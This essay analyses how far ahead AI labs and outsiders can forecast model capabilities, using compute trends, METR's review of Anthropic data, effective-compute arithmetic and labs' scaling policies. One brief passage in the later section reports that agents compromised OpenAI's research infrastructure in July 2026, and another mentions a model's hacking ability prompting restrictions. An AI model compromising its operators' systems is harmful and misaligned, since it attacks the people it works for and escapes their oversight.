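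Outsiders can use public figures to estimate how fast a lab's compute is growing. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while AI chips deliver about 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. Multiplying spending growth by this improvement gives compute growth of about 6 times a year for Anthropic and 4.5 for OpenAI. For comparison, the compute used in training runs has grown fivefold a year. If investors became less willing to pay, or a power shortage delayed several sites at once, the labs' compute would grow more slowly, and a forecaster would have reason to expect slower progress too.

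This limit is looser than a count of a lab's own buildings suggests, because a lab can also rent existing capacity. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was using only around 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the leading American labs together were probably using less than half. At least until a deal becomes public, an employee who knows that their lab is negotiating for a large share of the rest has an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the negotiations in satellite images.

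A small cluster does not guarantee a weak model either. At 40% utilisation, about 32,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. With Epoch AI's allowances for servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 50 megawatts. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. According to backslashN, this is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Nesov is less alarmed because the most dangerous abilities may need considerably more compute.

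Insiders gain little from knowing the exact number of chips at a site that outsiders can already see. They gain more from knowing how many of those chips the next run will get, when it will start, and whether a delivery is late. An OpenAI employee who knew that the company was about to put more than 100,000 GPUs into a single pretraining run had good reason to expect a much stronger model within the year. But the employee could not have predicted from that plan that the model would more than triple Opus 5's score on unfamiliar puzzles and barely beat it at software engineering.

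## Judgements by people who have seen inside information

Scaling results, early models and cluster plans each give insiders some advantage, but the combined advantage is hard to measure. Buck tried to express it as a number of months, *n*. He imagined choosing between a job at a frontier lab, with all the private information that comes with it, and a crystal ball showing him everything he would otherwise learn over the next *n* months. He then asked how large *n* would have to be for him to value the two equally.

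His answer was about 2.5 months. He had also asked people who work at AI companies, and their median answer was similar. He doesn't say how many he asked or how he chose them, and he would like somebody to do a proper survey.

This figure reflects how much the job would help Buck make AI go well, which includes choosing research projects and judging whom to trust, so it is not a direct estimate of a lead in forecasting AI progress. Buck also hears rumours and often talks to lab staff. Somebody who relies on newspapers would learn more from the job, so their *n* would be larger. The crystal ball would cover every lab, while the job mainly covers one, so for predicting that lab's next model, the job could well be worth more than 2.5 months.

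Buck ranks safety work first among three kinds of inside knowledge, and model capabilities second. Staff know how their company shapes a model's character, how it combines safety training with RL, and how colleagues react to signs that a model is misaligned. He doubts that staff learn about capabilities much earlier than everyone else, because labs now release most models soon after testing them.

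He ranks algorithms last. Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, despite having less compute and worse data, so he thinks the labs can't have many important secrets. Chinchilla and RL on chains of thought were exceptions, but both are now public. He also thinks no publicly known architecture change since GPT-1 matters for understanding alignment.

Much of the 2.5 months is therefore knowledge that would be of little help in predicting a benchmark score. The estimate also seems to date from spring 2026, because Buck describes Mythos as a model that Anthropic did not plan to release. Anthropic's internal scores later put its best model 8 to 16 weeks ahead of its best public one. That range includes 2.5 months partly by luck, since the two figures measure different things. If Buck had seen those scores, he might have given capabilities more weight. He expected the insiders' advantage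 to grow if one lab pulled ahead and faced less pressure to release its models.

### Objections to the estimate

Readers of Buck's post gave reasons to move the number in both directions. One argued that people learn more from running their own experiments than from reading other people's results. The commenter compared this to the difference between on-policy reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, and off-policy reinforcement learning, where it learns from a record of somebody else's. An employee can change one setting and see what happens, or question the colleague who ran the last experiment. If this is right, an outsider with all of a lab's results would still forecast less well than its experienced staff.

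Inside knowledge can also make people worse at understanding some things. Staff who are sure that their company has the secret to some ability may ignore outside research on it, much as established companies have dismissed start-ups they knew about. The commenter gave no example from AI, but one that would fit is that American lab employees were surprised by DeepSeek-V3. On such questions, *n* could even be negative.

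Another commenter pointed out that people inside a lab work on an idea for years before the lab knows whether it will succeed. Some of these ideas fail, but the commenter found them a much better guide than researchers' Twitter posts. The commenter also believed that labs had kept many trade secrets, and could not reconcile this with Buck's claim that open-weight models were close behind. Perhaps those models had been trained heavily on closed models' answers, or were worse than they looked, or the secrets did not matter much.

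One reply disputed Buck's first category, arguing that character training is already fairly open because OpenAI writes about its model spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and Anthropic writes about its models' personas. But outsiders cannot learn from a description of the intended behaviour how a company trains a model to behave that way, which is what Buck wanted to know.

### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

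In 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders from METR much of the information that Buck had imagined getting from a job. The METR team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny, they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which also includes pretraining and RL metrics and forecasts of a future model's metrics. METR worked from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. Earlier in the year, METR did a broader study with direct access to models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes testing the most capable internal models at Anthropic,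 Google, Meta and OpenAI, mainly to judge the risk of AI agents running without human knowledge.

METR estimated that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this implies that the pace without AI's help would have been 1.2 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Lorica, it also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

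Chan and Huamani (2026) mention some disagreement within METR's team in their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. According to Brinsa, most of the people who worked on the assessment accepted the doubling.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that the company said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could list the missing items in general terms. Bot Mutiny reports that they include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

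Of the missing information, the forecasts matter most to anyone who wants to know how well a lab can predict its own models. Anthropic evidently forecasts how a future model will perform, and METR has seen at least some of those forecasts. The public can't see them or check how accurate earlier ones were.

The researchers could not agree on a precise answer. METR wrote that its own staff and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about how to combine the redacted material. Its plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times is wide, given that the researchers had seen the company's internal metrics and were estimating progress that had already happened.

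Readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust, and METR was not wholly independent of Anthropic, the company it was assessing. It took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. One team member had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It is unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred, since the company was preparing to sell shares while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

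### What the access changed

In May, with much less information, METR (2026) had reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other complaints, METR thought a survey of how employees used the models was little evidence of the overall risk, because of the sample size, the wording of the questions, and earlier METR research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

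METR had seen some private material even then. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of acceleration, the survey questions, and five passages missing from the public version. This material let METR find weaknesses in Anthropic's argument, but Anthropic showed METR far more in the autumn.

The wider access helped METR judge Anthropic's next risk report, published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. That figure is consistent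 with the public wording, but a reader of the public version could just as easily have assumed 1.4.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The inside data therefore changed the assessment of how fast research was moving more than the assessment of immediate danger.

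The internal scores changed the measured growth in benchmark scores surprisingly little. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had already put growth at about 1.7 times the old rate in a Haiku model's system card, the document that accompanies a release. Adding the newer internal models raised the figure to 1.9. Both figures lie within METR's 95% confidence interval. The internal scores were more useful for showing that Anthropic had not simply made a single jump with Mythos. METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the current acceleration are redacted.

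People who saw only the published report disagreed about how much it should change their minds. Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly, arguing that insiders had been saying for some time that their private information pointed to rapid progress, so outsiders should have expected this result. He said METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

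Mowshowitz has a point, but insiders' public statements are hard to use as forecasts. For example, Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. A post from Redwood Research put the chance at around 6%, and said it would have been better if the company had defined its prediction more precisely and added intermediate ones. Outsiders could have used those to start checking the company's judgement well before 2027.

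Staff estimates of their own productivity are another kind of inside judgement. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic employees that internal models speed up their work about 12 times, and checks them against a simple model:

rate of discovery ∝ √(research labour × computing for experiments)

She reasons that discoveries must come two to three times as fast to double overall progress, because part of that progress comes from growth in training compute, which has not sped up. If the computing available for experiments stays the same, that takes four to nine times the labour. Since each discovery makes the next one harder, she raises the figure to perhaps 10, close to the 12 that the staff reported. But the 10 depends on several guesses, and METR's criticism of the February survey gives reason to doubt the 12.

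### A test with dated forecasts

Nobody has scored any of these judgements against later events. The employees Buck asked had to guess what they would have believed without their inside information, which is hard to do honestly. METR's assessment includes no forecasts for future models. In a better test, insiders and outsiders would answer the same questions on the same day, well before a model's release, and both groups would be scored afterwards.

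For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is a suitable measure:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. If an insider gives a 60% chance that the next model will pass some test, an outsider gives 30%, and the model passes, the insider scores 0.16 and the outsider 0.49.

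With repeated forecasts, researchers could measure the value of inside information in months, as Buck wanted to. Suppose insiders have an average score of 0.17 six months before a release, and outsiders don't match that score until three and a half months before it. Inside information would then have given insiders a lead of 2.5 months on those questions.

Insiders' predictions might also be more accurate because insiders are better forecasters. One way to separate skill from information is to show some outsiders the private data halfway through a forecasting study. METR's team could have recorded forecasts on August 12 and again on October 29, while a similar group without access did the same. The second group's improvement would show how much eleven weeks of ordinary news had helped everyone.

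A lab could use AI forecasters to test how much its private data changes predictions. It could run two copies of the same system on its own computers, give only one of them the data, and compare their forecasts. The copies would have equal skill, so any consistent difference would come from the data. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, though researchers still need to find out how well this carries over to other kinds.

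For quantities such as a capability score, forecasters should give a range, as Cotra did for METR's time horizon. The test would also need benchmarks with enough hard tasks that it does not run out of them, as METR did. Release dates should be scored separately, because insiders help decide them.

Testing whether insiders predict better than outsiders would take more than a handful of questions. If the insiders' true advantage is 0.05 on the Brier score, and the difference on a single question typically varies by 0.2, it takes about 64 independent questions to distinguish the advantage clearly from chance. Questions about one model aren't independent, because a model that beats expectations on one benchmark will often beat them on others. The test would therefore have to cover several releases, preferably from more than one lab.

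Labs would worry about giving away secrets, but their forecasts could stay sealed until the model is released. An independent organisation could hold the forecasts and the full list of questions, so that a lab could not quietly drop the questions it got wrong. If some forecasts would still reveal too much about a lab's methods after the release, the organisation could publish only the scores.

Questions written in advance can cover only abilities that somebody has thought of. The forecasters could also list, in their own words, what they expect the new model to do that no earlier model could. After the release, judges who did not know which lists came from insiders would compare them with what users had found. Insiders might predict every benchmark more accurately than outsiders but be no better at predicting new abilities.

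## How many model generations ahead a forecast can reach

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models that used up to 10,000 times less compute. That gap equals two of OpenAI's historical hundredfold steps between generations, or almost six years of growth at the recent industry rate of fivefold a year. But OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, so it had to hold only for the length of one training run. By the time a lab can afford 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, it will have changed its recipe many times, so GPT-4's curve, which holds only for GPT-4's recipe, won't describe the model that lab builds.

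Generations are an unreliable unit for measuring how far ahead a forecast reaches, because new model names don't come at regular intervals or mark regular increases in training compute. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4 and used less training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra followed 13 months later. Anthropic went from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 in about ten weeks. If a generation is a step from one named model to the next, "two generations ahead" could mean five months or five years, so a forecast also needs a date.

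### What two years of research do to a forecast

Researchers combine growth in hardware and improvements in recipes into one quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If a new recipe needs a third of the compute to reach the same result, the efficiency gain is 3. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), recipes become three times more efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024.

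Suppose a lab wants to forecast the model it will train in two years, when it expects to have 25 times its present compute. Its small runs use today's training recipe, so a curve fitted to them predicts only the effect of the 25-fold increase. If better recipes make training three times as efficient each year, the real model will have 225 times today's effective compute. The forecast will therefore underestimate effective compute by a factor of nine unless the lab also predicts how much its researchers will improve the recipe.

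If a model has a loss of 0.76, of which 0.50 is irreducible, and the exponent from the Chinchilla formula applies, the lab would forecast a loss of about 0.66, but the new model would reach 0.61. The difference of about 0.05 is more than half the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

The lab doesn't know the yearly factor either:

| Efficiency gain per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
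|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 times | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 10 times | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

If the factor could be anywhere from two to ten, the lab's estimate of effective compute in two years has a 25-fold range. That range is as large as the growth in hardware the lab expects over the same period.

Current estimates are even less certain. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. Compounded over two years, that range becomes 4 to 2,500. The figure of three comes from a 2024 study whose updated 95% interval is 1.5 to 64. In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about four, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

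Some of the highest estimates measure how quickly the compute needed to match existing capabilities falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, estimates that the least compute any model has used to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. But a developer can catch up with less compute by training a small model on a larger one's answers, and a lab trying to build the best model in the world has no better model to copy. The lower estimates are therefore probably closer for forecasting the frontier.

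The method can also be badly wrong when it uses few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Ho and colleagues warn that a careless analyst could extrapolate this to a yearly improvement in compute efficiency of 5^12, or 244 million, times.

A lab can measure its own past progress much better than outsiders can, because it knows how much compute each of its models used and can train models with an old recipe and a new one side by side. Outsiders often have to assume that all labs have equally good recipes at any given time. According to Epoch AI, one critic argued that because of this assumption, one published estimate could be up to nine times the true growth rate. Even with perfect records, a lab would have to guess whether the next two years of research will go like the last two.

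### Gains that a curve may already include

The error could be smaller than a factor of nine if some apparent research progress is really an effect of scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared modern transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. By the paper's extrapolation, most of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023 came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and from Chinchilla's way of dividing compute between model size and text, both of which improve efficiency more in larger models.

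If that pattern continues, part of next year's "research progress" will come from running today's recipe on a bigger cluster, and a lab's existing curve already includes that part. But the team extrapolated to 10^23 operations from experiments that used at most about 10^18. It also didn't run experiments on better data, which Epoch AI thinks is the more likely reason that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. A curve fitted to today's data can't include gains from better data.

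### The model in training, the next one, and the one after

For the model now in training, the lab has fixed most of the recipe and committed the chips. It can check the loss against a forecast that should be accurate to about 1%, and once an RL run is a third to half finished, it can predict the rest of that run fairly well. Particular abilities can still surprise the lab once it has the model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that on August 7, preliminary evidence of Astra's hacking ability led the company to restrict the model to more secure computers.

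For the next model, the lab has trial runs of a recipe that its researchers are still changing, and some of those changes will fail at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted by Epoch AI). Suppose ten changes each improve efficiency by 10% in small runs. If all ten work in the large model, efficiency improves by a factor of 2.6, and if only five do, by a factor of 1.6. An insider who has seen the trial runs can keep the uncertainty to roughly that range, but an outsider doesn't know which changes the lab is testing.

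Plans for the next model can also change within weeks, so even an employee's accurate schedule can soon be wrong. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In the week after the August restrictions, the chips allocated to Astra-class RL work fell by a further 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so total use hardly changed.

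For the model after that, a lab has little more than a budget. The lab knows its own compute plans, but outsiders can follow much of the data center construction, and both have to extrapolate the same trends. Outsiders can forecast well this far ahead. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 article which predicted that GPT-6 would probably not repeat GPT-5's drop in compute from GPT-4.5. A year later, OpenAI presented Astra as its largest training run so far.

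At this distance, missing one important new method may hurt a forecast more than a lab's private lead helps it. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. That is a difference of 16 points over two years. Anthropic's best internal model was 6.9 points ahead of its best public one in December 2026, but that gap is on a different index, so the comparison is rough.

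Insiders do start from a later model. On September 8, days after Astra became generally available, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Its post, which Liberty reproduces, credited a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". The public could still only forecast that model's capabilities, but OpenAI's staff could use it, so the first model they had to predict was the one after it.

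### OpenAI's dated research goals

Labs rarely make checkable predictions more than a year ahead. OpenAI came closest in an October 2025 livestream, when Sam Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust of our research program", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), a reprint of an Engadget report.

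On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the intern goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported strong progress towards the 2028 goal.

Altman's statement is hard to score as a forecast because "plausible" isn't a probability. His Brier score is a poor 0.49 if he meant 30% and a good 0.09 if he meant 70%. The statement was also a plan, and a company that puts its main research effort into a goal makes success more likely. Reaching the goal is therefore weaker evidence of its foresight than a correct prediction about a competitor would be.

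The definition is a bigger problem. In March, S5 Labs' *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers* (2026) described the planned intern as able to tackle specific research problems independently, from end to end. By September, the intern was described as working "under human direction". S5 Labs was paraphrasing, so OpenAI may never have promised independence, but nobody can settle the matter without a precise test published in advance. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose the target, decided what would count as reaching it, and judged whether it had succeeded.

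OpenAI's evidence fits the weaker wording. An automated classifier found that agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. Much of the other evidence is about usage, such as the median researcher using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices by mid-August. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organization tested six models in November, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. An intern doesn't have to meet that standard, so the result doesn't refute OpenAI's claim.

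An outsider could have made a similar forecast from public data. In January 2026, the longest time horizon was about five hours. At the doubling time of 135 days that Greenblatt had estimated for 2025, it would reach about 17 hours, or two working days, by September. That is close to "a few days", although the time horizon is measured at a 50% success rate. The calculation starts three months after Altman's livestream, so OpenAI may have had a small lead, but the comparison doesn't suggest that the company could forecast much further ahead than the public trend allowed.

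The 2028 goal is a better test because it lies further ahead. If OpenAI keeps to the 13-month gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, March 2028 will fall between the first and second whole-numbered models after Astra. But descriptions of the goal already differ. *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) reported a "fully automated" researcher, S5 Labs described a system that makes discoveries without human intervention, and in September OpenAI wrote of one that works "under human supervision". OpenAI still has time to publish a list of tasks, a limit on human help and the name of an outside judge, which would make the 2028 result much stronger evidence than the 2026 one.

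### How often safety policies require new tests

Labs have also had to decide how far they can scale before repeating a test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, published in September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities at every fourfold increase in effective compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and training recipes become three times as efficient each year, effective compute quadruples in about six months. This would take about seven months if efficiency doubled each year, and about four if it grew tenfold. The policy also required tests at least every three months, so at these rates the time limit would have come first.

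OpenAI set a shorter step, committing in 2023 to evaluate frontier models at every twofold increase during training, according to the passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Before that year's AI Safety Summit in the UK, OpenAI explained that it chose not to call its rules a scaling policy because better algorithms could make a model much more capable without much more scale.

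Anthropic's rule needed a safety margin because a model could cross a dangerous threshold between two tests. The policy mentioned a sixfold buffer, a little more than the fourfold step between tests. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted in its record of changes that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer. It could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk small because abilities were improving smoothly at the time.

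That admission is unusually direct evidence of how far ahead a lab could forecast. At the growth rates above, a sixfold increase in effective compute takes about eight months. Apple's researchers predicted average scores on familiar benchmarks to within two points over a similar increase in ordinary compute, but they used a fixed recipe and tests that their small models could already partly pass. Anthropic was trying to rule out abilities its models did not yet have.

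Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in finetuning, prompting and similar methods. Anthropic measured these improvements in time because it had no way to convert them into effective compute, and it had lengthened the limit from three months to six in October 2024. The policy also required forecasts of how test results would change before the next round of testing. Anthropic called these forecasts informal and said it would try to make them reliable enough for judging risk.

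The current rules depend more on dates and judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, calls for a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Mythos 5.2 came ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, so without that provision a model could appear and be replaced between two reports. OpenAI's current standards require evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

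### When AI speeds up the research

Faster research would make forecasts go out of date sooner. Suppose a forecast stays useful until training recipes have become nine times more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, the forecast lasts two years. If AI doubles the speed of research, efficiency improves ninefold in one year, so the forecast lasts only one year. It may still reach as many model generations ahead, because new models would also arrive sooner.

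Anthropic uses the same arithmetic to define its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If compute and efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of growth into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year.

Faster research could also reduce how many generations ahead a forecast can reach, because doubling the speed of research does not double the speed of building clusters. A generation here means a hundredfold rise in effective compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, a generation takes 20 months, and better training recipes contribute a factor of 6.5. If efficiency grows ninefold a year instead, a generation takes under 15 months, and recipes contribute a factor of 14. More of each generation then comes from discoveries nobody has made yet, and less from clusters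 the lab has already ordered.

OpenAI has already moved some product plans forward by about six months because of Astra, so an employee forecasting from the old plans would have predicted those products months too late. It is less clear how much AI speeds up research. METR (2026) wrote in July that many credible claims pointed to some acceleration of algorithmic progress, but that its size was hard to determine. METR later estimated that AI had roughly doubled overall progress at Anthropic, but the estimate still had a wide range.

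AI could also improve the forecasts. Agents can tune small models, look for bugs and do more trial runs than people have time for. OpenAI reports that experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026, though its supply of compute had also grown. Better trial runs would help forecast the next model more than the one after it, whose recipe may depend on ideas that no agent has tried.

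How short the reach could become depends on whether faster research speeds up later research. Economists describe this with a number, *r*, defined so that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. If research were fully automated, progress would keep accelerating if *r* were above 1, but the acceleration would fade if it were below 1. Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of compute will probably prevent the most extreme outcomes, but puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a single year at around 15% if AI research becomes automated. At that speed, recipes would become nine times more efficient in about ten weeks.
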